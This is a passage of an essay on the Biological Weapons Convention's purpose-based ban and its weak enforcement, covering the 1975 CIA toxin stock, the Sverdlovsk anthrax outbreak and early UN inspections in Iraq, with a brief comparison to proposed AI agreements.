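# Purpose-based bans: the general-purpose criterion of the Biological Weapons Convention and its lessons for AI agreements

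## What the Biological Weapons Convention bans and who can judge a breach

The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty in which states give up biological weapons, meaning disease-causing agents such as bacteria and viruses, and toxins, the poisons that organisms produce. It was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. The UN General Assembly approved the text in December 1971 by 110 votes to none. Governments could sign the treaty from 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975, once 22 of them had ratified it. According to the *Biological Weapons Convention* page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 189 states are now parties and another four have signed without ratifying.

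The Biological Weapons Convention is short. Its fifteen articles are barely half as long as one article of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty on poison gas and similar weapons, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, an introductory note for the UN by the international lawyer Tuzmukhamedov. Part of the reason is that the convention does not list forbidden germs. It bans agents according to their purpose, a rule that lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, although the phrase does not appear in the treaty. Proposals to prohibit military or harmful uses of artificial intelligence often take the same form and face the same difficulty, because whether somebody has broken the rule depends on what a thing is for, and someone has to be in a position to judge that. In more than fifty years, no body acting under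 the convention has formally found a party in breach, although the Soviet Union, for one, broke it on a very large scale.

### The wording of Article I

The first of Article I's two paragraphs commits each party "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" certain biological agents and toxins, namely those "of types and in quantities that have no justification". The purposes that can justify holding them are "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" ones.

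The ban covers every stage from developing a stock to keeping it. It does not mention research, and the convention does not define where research ends and development begins. The words "never in any circumstances" mean that a state may not keep germs even to retaliate in kind. Tuzmukhamedov reads them as a renunciation of reciprocity.

"Types" refers to the kind of agent. If an organism, or a particular preparation of it, has no plausible peaceful use, the convention bans even the smallest sample. But many dangerous agents have peaceful uses. Manufacturers grow live pathogens to make vaccines, and doctors inject minute doses of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, to treat muscle spasms.

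For agents of that sort, the word "quantities" sets the limit, and a party may hold only as much as the peaceful activity needs. The drafters understood that an excessive quantity was enough to make a holding illegal, even though the "and" between types and quantities might suggest that it has to fail on both counts. James Leonard, who headed the American delegation that negotiated the treaty in Geneva, told senators that keeping more of a medically useful toxin than the medical work required would not comply. His testimony appears in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the record of Senate hearings on the US intelligence agencies.

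"Justification" is the hardest word in the paragraph to interpret. It relates the quantity held to the work it is held for. The convention does not specify amounts, how large a margin a laboratory may allow itself, or whether the holder must show that a stock is justified or the accuser must show that it is not.

The convention only loosely defines the purposes it permits. Tuzmukhamedov suggests that "prophylactic" and "protective" may cover antidotes, vaccines and methods of treatment, as well as protective clothing and filtration systems. Article X, on scientific cooperation, adds the prevention of disease, but the convention does not define "other peaceful purposes". Work on defences against biological weapons is lawful and may involve handling the same agents an attacker would use.

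The second paragraph of Article I bans "weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed" to use the agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". It makes no allowance for quantity, so a state cannot defend a bomb built to spread plague on the grounds that it has only one. The rule still depends on purpose, because somebody must decide what the object was designed to do, but the evidence is usually in the object. A bursting charge or a spray nozzle of a certain size is better evidence of its maker's aims than a flask of bacteria. Equipment with ordinary uses, such as a crop sprayer, remains ambiguous.

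### Justification and intent

Under the first paragraph of the convention's definition, the legal question is whether a peaceful activity can account for what a state holds. Writers on the convention often loosely describe this as a test of intent, though neither "intent" nor "intention" appears in the paragraph. *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021), a guide for diplomats from the UN's disarmament research institute, calls the definition "intent-based". But an official who keeps too large a stock out of thrift or inertia, with no thought of harming anybody, still puts the state in breach. A government with hostile plans that holds only what its vaccine programme needs would be hard to fault under this paragraph until it produced more.

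The rule is objective in its wording, but in practice applying it often depends on proof of intent. Suppose a state has a large fermentation plant and says that it makes animal vaccine. The plant's volume alone may not settle whether this is true, because vaccine makers also need volume. An investigator would then look at who gave the orders, why the site was secret and whether the army ran it, all of which bear on what people meant to do. Such evidence matters most when the amounts are plausible for peaceful work, and is unnecessary when they are far out of proportion to any peaceful use.

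The parties have added to Article I without amending it. At review conferences, held about every five years, they record what Revill and colleagues describe as additional understandings, which are agreed statements that interpret a provision or guide its application. At the second conference, in 1986, with genetic engineering in mind, they confirmed that the article covers new scientific developments. In 2006 they agreed that it covers natural and artificially created or altered agents and their components, whether they attack people, animals or plants. The Seventh BWC Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) reprints the 2006 text, in which the parties also declared that using such agents for anything but peaceful purposes is effectively a violation of Article I, which does not mention use. They described releasing harmful pathogens into the open air without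 a peaceful justification as inconsistent with the article, and they rejected any reservation that would allow retaliation. None of these understandings sets an amount for any agent.

### Why the drafters chose this form

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of germs in war. It began as a prohibition on poison gas, and the negotiators extended it to bacteriological methods at Poland's suggestion. States could still make and store these weapons, and a number of them reserved the right to use them against an enemy who used them first.

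After the Second World War, governments tried and failed to ban biological weapons as part of general disarmament. By the late 1960s, progress was held up because biological weapons were being negotiated together with chemical weapons. Armies considered chemical weapons militarily important, and an agreement on them was far off. In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating a separate ban on biological weapons first, and its draft convention of July 1969 already banned agents of types and in quantities that had no peaceful justification.

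The United States came to support the British plan that autumn. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons unilaterally and backed a separate treaty. According to Leonard's testimony, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird had recommended this because he thought the country was safer without such weapons whether or not others gave them up. The Soviet Union and most non-aligned states objected to separating biological from chemical weapons, since they worried more about chemical weapons and feared that no action on them would follow. Moscow changed its position in 1971, and on 5 August the American and Soviet delegations submitted identical drafts.

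The drafters favoured a test of purpose for two reasons. Weapons programmes need the same organisms as vaccine makers and hospital laboratories, so a flat ban on possession would have stopped medical work as well as weapons programmes. Biology was also changing, and a list drawn up in 1971 would have covered only the agents known then. The American renunciation of biological weapons had already shown how quickly a category can leave something out. Nixon's order of November 1969 did not clearly cover toxins, and the White House had to issue a second one in February 1970. The treaty covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes those synthesised in a laboratory as well as those extracted from animals such as clams.

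They also accepted that nobody would check compliance. Leonard told the senators that the United States had entered into the treaty "knowing that we could not know" what other countries were doing. Stocks of germs are small and easy to hide, and one senator remarked that any society able to brew beer could make a biological weapon. The United States accepted this because it had decided to rely on vaccines and other defensive measures, so a cheating adversary would not upset a balance of biological forces. As a result, the ban depends on facts about purpose, but the treaty came into force without any means of collecting them.

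### Bright lines and purpose tests

Lawyers would call the first paragraph of Article I a purpose test, a legal test that depends on what a thing or activity is for. With a bright-line rule, by contrast, an inspector can establish a breach by counting or measuring, without judging purpose. Examples are a limit of one gram of toxin X per state and a ban on a named organism.

A bright-line rule is easy to apply but can soon become outdated. Testimony to the Church Committee (1975) by Edward Schantz, a biochemist who had spent 28 years at Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological laboratory in Maryland, illustrates the problem. He had worked out how to purify the nerve poison that some shellfish accumulate from the plankton they eat. The procedure took several years to develop but was no longer difficult by 1975. His new laboratory at the University of Wisconsin had recently helped to establish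 the molecule's structure and was altering it in the hope of finding new local anaesthetics. A treaty that banned only the original toxin by name would not have covered the altered molecules, and a limit set when purification was difficult would soon have looked odd. The general-purpose criterion covers both the original toxin and its altered forms.

The purpose test is hard to apply. To decide whether a stock is justified, a judge needs to know what research is under way, how much material it consumes and whether the stated work is the real work. The holder has most of that information. To apply a bright-line limit on quantity, a judge would need only access to the store and a scale. Leonard, who had helped to write the purpose test, wanted a firmer rule inside his own government. He urged a "categorical ruling-out of whole areas of activity", so that laboratory scientists would have no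 doubt about what was off limits.

A fixed limit on quantity also has a weakness when the substance has legitimate uses. A low limit obstructs medicine, while a high one permits a small arsenal. The Chemical Weapons Convention later combined fixed limits with a test of purpose, but the Biological Weapons Convention has only the test of purpose.

### Who can judge a breach

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and an attempt to add one by protocol collapsed in 2001. Most arms treaties of the same period included some way to check compliance. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, Latin America's nuclear-free zone had its own agency, and the agreements between Washington and Moscow relied on satellites, radar and other instruments that needed no access to the other side's territory. The Convention's permanent staff is the Implementation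 Support Unit, which the parties created in 2006. It had three people when Revill and colleagues described it, does administrative work, and would disappear if the parties failed to renew its mandate.

Under Article V, the parties undertake to consult one another and to cooperate in solving any problem that arises, directly or through international procedures within the UN. The review conferences of 1986 and 1991 made this procedure more definite, in part by letting any party request a formal consultative meeting. The parties have also agreed that a state accused of a breach should give a specific and timely answer, but nothing obliges it to open a laboratory to inspectors. They have held formal consultative meetings over two accusations, one made by Cuba in 1997 and the other by Russia in 2022.

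Under Article VI, a state can complain to the UN Security Council about a suspected breach. It must supply all possible evidence, the Council may open an investigation, and every party to the convention undertakes to cooperate. A substantive Council decision needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A permanent member can therefore block an investigation of itself or an ally. No state had used Article VI by the Seventh BWC Review Conference in 2011, but Russia did so in 2022.

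Only Article VII, on emergency help, refers to a body deciding that a violation has occurred. It requires parties to assist a state if the Security Council decides that a violation has exposed that state to danger. The same veto therefore applies to this decision.

In principle, the parties can also judge a breach together. The 2006 understandings preserve their prerogative to consider cases of alleged non-compliance jointly and to make "appropriate decisions", so a review conference could declare that a state had broken the treaty. In practice, the parties adopt their conclusions by consensus, so the accused state can block such a declaration if it is present. They have sometimes avoided this problem. By the 1996 conference, Iraq had admitted to activities that violated the convention. The parties left the admission out of the Final Document, as Revill and colleagues recount, which made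 agreement on the rest possible.

These arrangements make it important to be exact about what "found in breach" means. People use the phrase for four quite different things.

| Level | Who reaches it | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | Any government, defector, journalist or scientist | A claim that somebody still has to test |
| National compliance judgment | One government, in a published conclusion about another state | That government's official position, which binds nobody else |
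| Investigators' finding | An international inspection or fact-finding body | A conclusion on the facts, usually without a ruling on the treaty |
| Formal finding | The treaty's parties acting together, or the UN Security Council | A decision that a state has broken the treaty |

The convention's record contains many allegations and a fair number of national compliance judgments. Findings by investigators are rarer, and the main ones come from outside the convention. The UN commission that inspected Iraq worked under a Security Council resolution. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged use of biological weapons but has no comparable power over a suspected stockpile. The claim that nobody has ever found a party in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention is true only of formal findings under the convention. It does not mean that violations went unnoticed or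 that the evidence for them was always weak.

### Eleven grams of shellfish toxin

A small American case from the convention's first months shows how Article I might apply to actual quantities. In the spring of 1975 a CIA officer described an old project at Fort Detrick in response to a call from the agency's director, William Colby, for reports of questionable past activities. The agency searched its storerooms and on 20 May found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a vault roughly eight feet by ten. Under Nixon's orders of 1969 and 1970, the toxin should have been destroyed, apart from small amounts for research. A retired branch chief said he had decided on his own to keep it, because isolating it had taken so much effort that destroying it made no sense to him. The agency's former director, Richard Helms, testified that he had believed it was destroyed.

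Schantz estimated that the eleven grams of shellfish toxin in the vault were about a third of all that anyone had ever produced. Two or three tenths of a milligram, injected by a dart, would probably kill a person, so the vault held about 37,000 to 55,000 lethal doses. He expected the toxin to be as strong as on the day it was made.

Under Article I, however, the question is whether the CIA held more of the toxin than peaceful purposes justified, not how lethal it was. The toxin plainly has peaceful uses. Food inspectors needed it to calibrate the test that keeps poisonous shellfish off the market, and physiologists used it to study how nerves transmit signals. After the presidential orders, the Defense Department listed what its laboratories needed to keep for public health and defensive research. One entry allowed 1.53 milligrams of shellfish toxin and another 2 grams, which on Schantz's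 estimate is itself several thousand lethal doses. The CIA's 11 grams were more than five times the two entries combined. Schantz also recalled that when the Army division that had stored the toxin was closing, he asked for whatever it had left over, for public health work. He received 100 milligrams and assumed that this was everything, but more than a hundred times as much went to the vault.

None of this gives an exact ceiling. The Defense Department's lists covered its own laboratories, and Schantz had been supplying researchers in many countries, so the whole field's legitimate demand was more than 2 grams. But a justification has to connect the stock to some activity, and the toxin in the vault was connected to none. Schantz agreed with the committee's chief counsel that the toxin could not be put to benign use while it sat there. The paperwork that did exist pointed to a different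 purpose, since a 1967 memorandum approving the CIA project listed, among its functions, a stockpile of lethal and incapacitating agents ready for operational use.

The senators then discussed a possible remedy. Medical schools had asked for the toxin, and Senator Charles Mathias asked whether the government could lawfully give it to them. Even Leonard, who had negotiated the treaty, mixed the two readings of Article I in his replies. He first said that the treaty does not permit an excess, even if the holder means to put it to peaceful use eventually. Mathias asked about dividing the stock among several schools so that none received more than its research required, and Leonard saw no objection. When pressed again, he answered that "the question really is one of intent", and that holding the material in reserve for some other possible use would be illegitimate. So the same 11 grams could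 be unlawful if kept by one holder and lawful if divided among twenty. That is a sensible result, but it means that the total weight alone cannot determine whether the stock is lawful.

The hearings overstated how clear it was that the United States was in breach when the toxin was discovered. The committee's chairman, Frank Church, spoke of five years' disregard of an international commitment, but the convention bound the United States only from March 1975. For most of those five years, the officers had disobeyed only their own president. Article II then gave each party nine months, until 26 December, to destroy its stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes, and the toxin turned up eight weeks into that period. Keeping it into 1976 would have been very hard to defend.

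A numerical limit would have made the stock easier to condemn once somebody had found it, but would have done little to help anyone find it. Although Schantz said there was no question that the president's order covered shellfish toxin, the Army's inventory of February 1970 omitted the 11 grams, as a Defense Department witness confirmed to the Church Committee. The stock was discovered because a director had asked for confessions and an insider acted on conscience.

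The Senate committee could examine the disobedience, but it had no authority to interpret the treaty for anyone else. Another party could have asked for consultations under Article V, and the United States would have owed it cooperation. A complaint under Article VI would have gone to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto. Leonard could not imagine a foreign government bringing a charge if the toxin went openly to medical research. In January 1976 the heads of all federal departments and agencies certified to the president that they had been in full compliance as of 26 December. No other party had a way to check the certification.

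## The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

Other parties had no way to check Soviet assurances either, and those were false. The Soviet Union had been running the largest known biological weapons programme for as long as the convention had been in force, yet a Soviet statement in January 1989 still maintained that the country had never developed, produced or possessed such weapons.

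### Weapons work in civilian institutes

The Soviet leadership enlarged its programme while its diplomats were agreeing to the ban. The Communist Party's Central Committee approved the expansion at the very end of 1971, according to the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg's testimony in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2014). Leitenberg adds that the American and Soviet negotiators had dropped the British draft treaty's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Dropping the research ban made cheating easier, because a government could describe suspicious work as research.

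Much of the new work went into institutes that were officially civilian. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, a collection of declassified documents, summarise a September 1992 memorandum whose unnamed author had spent years gathering information from former Soviet participants. Those participants described how Moscow began in the early 1970s to move weapons research into existing civilian institutions and set up new ones, under a directorate called Biopreparat. Biopreparat also made ordinary vaccines and medicines, so it had peaceful work to show anyone who asked.

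The armed forces had their own laboratories. One was in Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals.

### The outbreak and the questions of March 1980

In April and May 1979 at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. The disease mainly affects grazing animals, and people usually catch it through the skin from infected animals or their products. In October a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt published the first report abroad, a brief account of a germ accident. Early in 1980 it reported that an explosion at a secret military installation had killed about a thousand people. That death toll was far too high, and there was probably no explosion. People who had worked in the programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent.

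In October 1979 the CIA saw too little evidence to blame the deaths on an illegal store of germs. Analysts then reviewed satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring and found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister. By mid-March 1980 an interagency committee saw a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. According to an *Intelligence Assessment* later published by the State Department, the department dissented, arguing that the accident pointed to stocks of a biological weapon but did not show current production. The disagreement mattered less in law because keeping such a stock was itself a breach of the convention.

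The convention's first review conference was then meeting in Geneva, from 3 to 21 March. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* reported that a State Department spokesman had announced "disturbing indications" of a Soviet violation, and that American diplomats had raised their concern with the Soviet side at the conference and asked Moscow for more information. Moscow replied that people had eaten contaminated meat after a natural outbreak among livestock. On 24 March the Soviet news agency Tass published an article titled "A Germ of Lying", which accused Washington of stirring up the arms race and casting doubt on the convention.

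The United States did not complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and had used it in January to block a resolution on its invasion of Afghanistan. The evidence consisted of satellite images, intercepts and informants' reports, which the intelligence agencies had good reason to keep secret. At the end of March the State Department asked instead for confidential talks between the two countries' medical, public health and veterinary specialists. In August, dissatisfied with the Soviet replies, it opened discussions with Britain.

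The United States and the Soviet Union were also negotiating about chemical weapons, and a U.S. State Department history of the period lists the news from Sverdlovsk among the things that set those talks back. The Americans were already insisting on on-site inspection, which the Soviet side refused.

How much each of these reasons counted can only be inferred, but officials certainly considered a formal charge. A secret fifteen-page memorandum from about 1982 covered what would count as a violation and how to bring the case before the relevant international bodies. No complaint followed. In January 1984 the Reagan administration sent Congress a report on Soviet non-compliance with arms control agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention. Because this was a national judgment, the government could publish it without a vote by other countries and without showing all its evidence.

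### The contaminated meat

Better intelligence about the accident would not have settled the American case, because the spores could have escaped from lawful work on vaccines or defences, as some Western scientists pointed out. American analysts responded by arguing from the quantity released. In March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency reasoned that so many infections required a large release, and that a large release ruled out peaceful medical research. An army paper of October 1981 put the amount at tens of kilograms. In its public case of 1986, the Defense Intelligence Agency conceded that research on disease and toxins can always look ambiguous, but maintained that the anthrax work at Sverdlovsk went beyond the level that the convention allows. The analysts were applying the purpose test indirectly, inferring the quantity from the deaths and the purpose from the quantity.

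Meanwhile the Soviet explanation gained respectable support. The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long argued for a ban on biological weapons, to look at its evidence, and he was not persuaded. To explain why deaths had continued for nearly two months, analysts supposed that some victims had inhaled spores and others had later eaten infected meat. Meselson saw no evidence of intestinal cases and came to doubt the agency's sources, most of whom were passing on what Soviet doctors had told them. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Anthrax was endemic in the region, and veterinarians had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones.

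The agencies' credibility had also suffered from a parallel accusation that Soviet allies were using a fungal poison, "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia. The Congressional Research Service (1983) noted that some observers saw room for doubt and advised against relying too heavily on the evidence. Investigators including Meselson later found the charge unsubstantiated.

According to a 1986 memorandum, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979, and Soviet Compliance*, Moscow refused for years to discuss Sverdlovsk despite repeated American approaches. Moscow then gave a briefing at the second review conference that autumn, and later gave the American embassy a two-and-a-half-page report. In April 1988 Soviet physicians presented their account at meetings in three American cities. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, with 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases. Meselson, who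 had arranged the meetings, called the explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

A cable shows that the U.S. State Department (1988) did not object to such contacts but also wanted Moscow to answer the government's concerns through official channels. Neither channel could settle the matter while Sverdlovsk remained closed to foreigners.

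### Defectors, an admission and a map

The first solid evidence about the programme as a whole came from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat later known as Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992. Their accounts suggested that the American accusations of the 1980s had understated the programme.

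Britain and the United States raised Pasechnik's information privately with Mikhail Gorbachev's government in the spring of 1990. Their case for a complaint was far stronger than in 1980, but the Soviet Union still had its Security Council veto, and a public case would have rested largely on the testimony of one identifiable man. They were also negotiating with Gorbachev over German unification and cuts in nuclear and conventional forces, and had little wish to embarrass him. Other parties to the convention could have complained but did not have the evidence.

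In February 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Russian President Boris Yeltsin told President George Bush that the American accusations were correct and that an accident at a biological weapons installation had caused the outbreak. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. On 11 April he issued a decree promising that Russia would adhere to the convention. In an interview published in May he said that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". He added that the authorities had ordered the Sverdlovsk production facilities scrapped after the accident, but that the laboratories had simply moved to another region.

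Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues then traced the source of the anthrax in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (*Science*, 1994). The team visited the city in June 1992 and August 1993. Local officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so they reconstructed the outbreak from a government list of 68 dead, compiled to compensate the families, along with grave markers, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, also directed interviews with survivors and with the relatives and friends of the dead. The team documented 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

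The researchers next tried to work out where patients had been during the day in the first week of April. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, some of them survivors, and placed 60 of them in a narrow zone about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five patients who neither lived nor worked in the zone had attended classes for army reservists at a base next to the compound. The classes began on Monday 2 April and the men went home each evening, which indicates that they were infected during the day that week.

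Livestock also died of anthrax in six villages to the south, all on an extension of the zone and up to 50 kilometres from the compound. In one, Abramovo, veterinary records listed the deaths of seven sheep and a cow from 5 April onwards, and villagers said that nobody there had caught the disease. The local animal outbreak that Soviet officials had blamed was therefore real, but it had the same cause as the human one.

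Investigators used weather records from the city's airport to date the release to 2 April, when the wind blew along the line of cases from four in the morning until seven in the evening. The wind did not blow that way again before the first patient fell ill two days later, and it did so in fewer than 2 per cent of the readings for the rest of April. A single release could account for the long epidemic because experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks. Earlier estimates had people falling ill within six days of inhaling spores, which had seemed to count against a single release. Counting from 2 April, the longest interval before illness in Sverdlovsk was 43 days.

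The study confirmed the main American claim and undermined some of the evidence for it. In 1980 the CIA had thought it suspicious that the army handled the outbreak almost alone, but Meselson and colleagues found that soldiers had taken little or no part in the medical response. They disagreed more sharply with the American agencies over quantity, estimating that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, while the agencies had argued for kilograms. William Patrick, a veteran of the former US weapons programme, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at the study's figure, and Alibek said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

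If the low estimate is right, the amount released is no evidence of a weapons purpose, since a defensive laboratory might have lost as much. Officials at the compound said they had been developing a better vaccine. The paper ends by saying that what was going on there remained to be learned. Epidemiology could trace the anthrax to a building, but the general-purpose criterion turned on what the people inside were doing, and the evidence on that came from Yeltsin and the defectors. The study was also not an official finding. A local university had invited the team, and private foundations had paid for the work.

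Parts of the Russian state never accepted Yeltsin's account. The head of the committee Yeltsin had set up to oversee chemical and biological disarmament doubted in 1992 that the infection had started at the military site. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior officer in the defence ministry's directorate for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, said that in 1979 the compound had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines. He acknowledged that a workshop had earlier copied American biological bombs and that the army had tested them on an island in the Aral Sea, but he claimed that the purpose was protective, to learn what an attack would look like.

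### Visits to dual-use sites

American and British specialists began visiting Soviet institutes before Yeltsin's admission, and toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They left convinced that they had seen parts of a weapons programme, though their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. Alibek was on the Soviet team that visited Fort Detrick and other American sites that December. By his later account, he saw that the Americans had no weapons programme, then found that his superiors wanted a report saying that they had one.

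In September 1992, after talks in Moscow, the United States, Britain and Russia formalized the exchange. Russia confirmed that it had ended offensive research and was cutting its military biological staff. The joint statement provided for visits to non-military biological sites at any time, with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews and recording, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. After the first visits to Russia, Russian teams would visit comparable sites in the other two countries on the same terms. Visits to military sites were to follow. Although the three states were the convention's depositaries, the governments that keep its official papers, they ran the process outside the convention and without the other parties.

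Western teams visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. Russian teams then visited three sites in the United States and one in Britain. Both sides reported concerns. At Pokrov, a veterinary complex east of Moscow, the Western visitors saw bunkers built to withstand attack. A vaccine maker does not normally need these, though a state preparing for nuclear war might want to protect its vaccine supply. The Russians focused on a plant at Vigo, Indiana, which the US Army had built in the Second World War to make biological weapons and Pfizer had later used to produce antibiotics. They argued that the plant still had its wartime potential.

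These quarrels came from the terms of Article I as much as from bad faith, since visitors could see what a building was capable of but not what it was for. Reciprocity made the quarrels worse, because Russia could answer each Western suspicion with one of its own about an American plant. Visits on equal terms also treated Russia, which had admitted to a weapons programme, and two states without one as equally suspect. American companies worried about losing trade secrets to foreign inspectors.

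The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military laboratories, the sites that mattered most to London and Washington. The last visits took place in early 1994, and the talks lapsed over the next two years. The United States and Britain still did not complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Russia could have blocked a complaint with the veto it had inherited from the Soviet Union, whereas the talks, while they lasted, gave Western experts access to Russian sites. Washington also needed Yeltsin's cooperation in securing and dismantling the Soviet nuclear arsenal. By the time the talks had clearly failed, the admitted violation was several years old and the evidence for a continuing one was disputed.

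### "In violation" and "concerns"

Since then the accusation has appeared mainly in an annual report that US law requires the president to send to Congress. The April 2025 edition, the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), covers 2024, and no 2026 edition appears to have come out. The report uses "violation" only for conduct that the United States has determined to be contrary to a treaty obligation. It uses "compliance concerns" where the government has reason to suspect a breach but the facts or the law are too uncertain for a determination. Its wording on four parties to the Biological Weapons Convention differs accordingly.

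| State | Programme, in the 2025 report | Compliance, in the 2025 report | The state's own position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" | "in violation of its obligations under Articles I and II" | Denies the charge and says the United States has published no "concrete facts" (2005) |
| North Korea | "has an offensive BW program" | "in violation of its obligations under Articles I and II" | Says it has not a "single biological weapon" (2005) |
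| Iran | "has not abandoned its intention" to do offensive research and development | Activities "continue to raise concerns" under Article I | Has publicly renounced biological weapons |
| China | Had an offensive programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s | Past activities raise "concerns" under Article I; too little information to judge Article II | Says it complies and never had an active programme |

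The Russian and North Korean replies of 2005 come from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Names Alleged Treaty Violators*, and the positions of Iran and China come from its *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* (2024).

The U.S. State Department says it has difficulty telling Iran's permitted public health research, drug production and biodefence from prohibited work. It suspects that Iran is keeping the ability to turn legitimate research into weapons production on its leaders' orders, but does not know whether they have given such an order. This uncertainty matters because the department's report defines a biological warfare programme as a "leadership-approved effort" to obtain agents for use or potential use as a weapon. Article I does not require leadership approval, so the American definition adds a question about intent that is not in the treaty.

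In the passage on China, the finding covers activities in which China "previously engaged", but the analysis that follows describes toxin research by Chinese military medical institutions in 2024. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Chinese officials had refused to meet their American counterparts to discuss the subject for the second year running.

The US assessment of Russia's compliance has changed over time. In 2005 the State Department declared that Moscow maintained an offensive programme in violation of the convention. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, the department's 2010 report found no evidence that Russia's dual-use research was inconsistent with the treaty, but left open whether Russia had met its obligations. In 2017 the department complained that Russia had not documented the destruction of what it inherited from the Soviet programme. By 2024 it again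 found Russia in violation.

In its 2025 report, the American government says that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme without dismantling it, is renovating a military institute near Moscow that once worked on viral weapons, and has never listed its defence ministry's sites in the annual declarations that parties exchange. The published report gives no quantity of any agent, and some findings appear only in secret annexes. Readers outside the American government can see why it is suspicious but cannot make for themselves the judgment that Article I requires.

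Such judgments can go wrong, as the case of Cuba shows. In a 2005 report, American policymakers said that Cuba had at least a limited offensive programme, while the intelligence agencies held unanimously that this was unclear. In 2010 the State Department said that the available information did not indicate any prohibited activity.

The United States has imposed sanctions on Russian institutes and companies, most recently in May 2024, but it held no talks with Russia about the convention that year. Russia now makes its own accusations. The state broadcaster RT's *МИД* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a Russian diplomat told a UN General Assembly committee that his country was still waiting for American answers about military biological work in Ukraine. Earlier that month, the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026) described conflicting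 official accounts of how an employee of a Russian plague research institute had died. Plague institutes do ordinary public health work, and a death at one does not suggest a weapons programme. But other parties to the convention can only ask Russia for an explanation, as in 1980.

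## Iraq: inferring a weapons purpose from quantities of growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors showed that Iraq had run an offensive biological weapons programme, which its government was still denying. Much of their case rested on growth medium, the nutrient material in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts of it to identify infections and vaccine makers use large amounts, so the inspectors had to infer Iraq's purpose from the quantity.

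### The inspectors' mandate

The inspectors were not enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention. Iraq signed it in May 1972 but ratified it only on 19 June 1991, according to Ampeid's *Iraq*, a database entry on the country's treaties. Iraq had made and filled its weapons before then, when the convention's ban did not yet bind it.

The inspectors' authority came instead from the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), which set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to accept the destruction, under international supervision, of all its biological weapons and stocks of agents, and of the related research, development and manufacturing facilities. The resolution therefore covered research, which Article I of the convention does not mention. Iraq had fifteen days to declare the amounts, types and locations of its holdings. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would then inspect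 the declared sites and any others it chose.

Iraq soon violated these terms, and the Council condemned it in August. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 707* (1991) allowed inspectors to demand immediate and unrestricted access to any site, record or vehicle, and to fly anywhere over the country. Iraq had a strong reason to appear cooperative, because the embargo on its exports would remain until the Council agreed that it had met the weapons terms.

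Unlike the convention, the two resolutions also assigned the burden of proof. Iraq had to disclose everything, and UNSCOM had to verify the disclosure. In August 1998 Iraq tried to reverse this, arguing that UNSCOM must either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare that Iraq had complied. UNSCOM refused, arguing that Iraq controlled access to the most important information. It explained its position in its last full report on disarmament, carried in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999).

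### Thirty-nine tonnes

Until mid-1995, Iraq maintained that it had done only defensive research. It described a programme of ten people at one site, Salman Pak, who wrote ten basic papers on three kinds of bacteria before the work stopped in 1990. If this had been true, the programme might well have been lawful even for a party to the convention.

UNSCOM was slow to test the story. It sent only three purely biological teams before 1994, then about twenty between April 1994 and April 1995. In autumn 1994 its staff reviewed everything they had and tried to draw up a material balance, a comparison of what Iraq had acquired with what its declared activities could account for. They also interviewed more than fifty Iraqis, according to the UN documents compiled on the Federation of American Scientists' page *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*.

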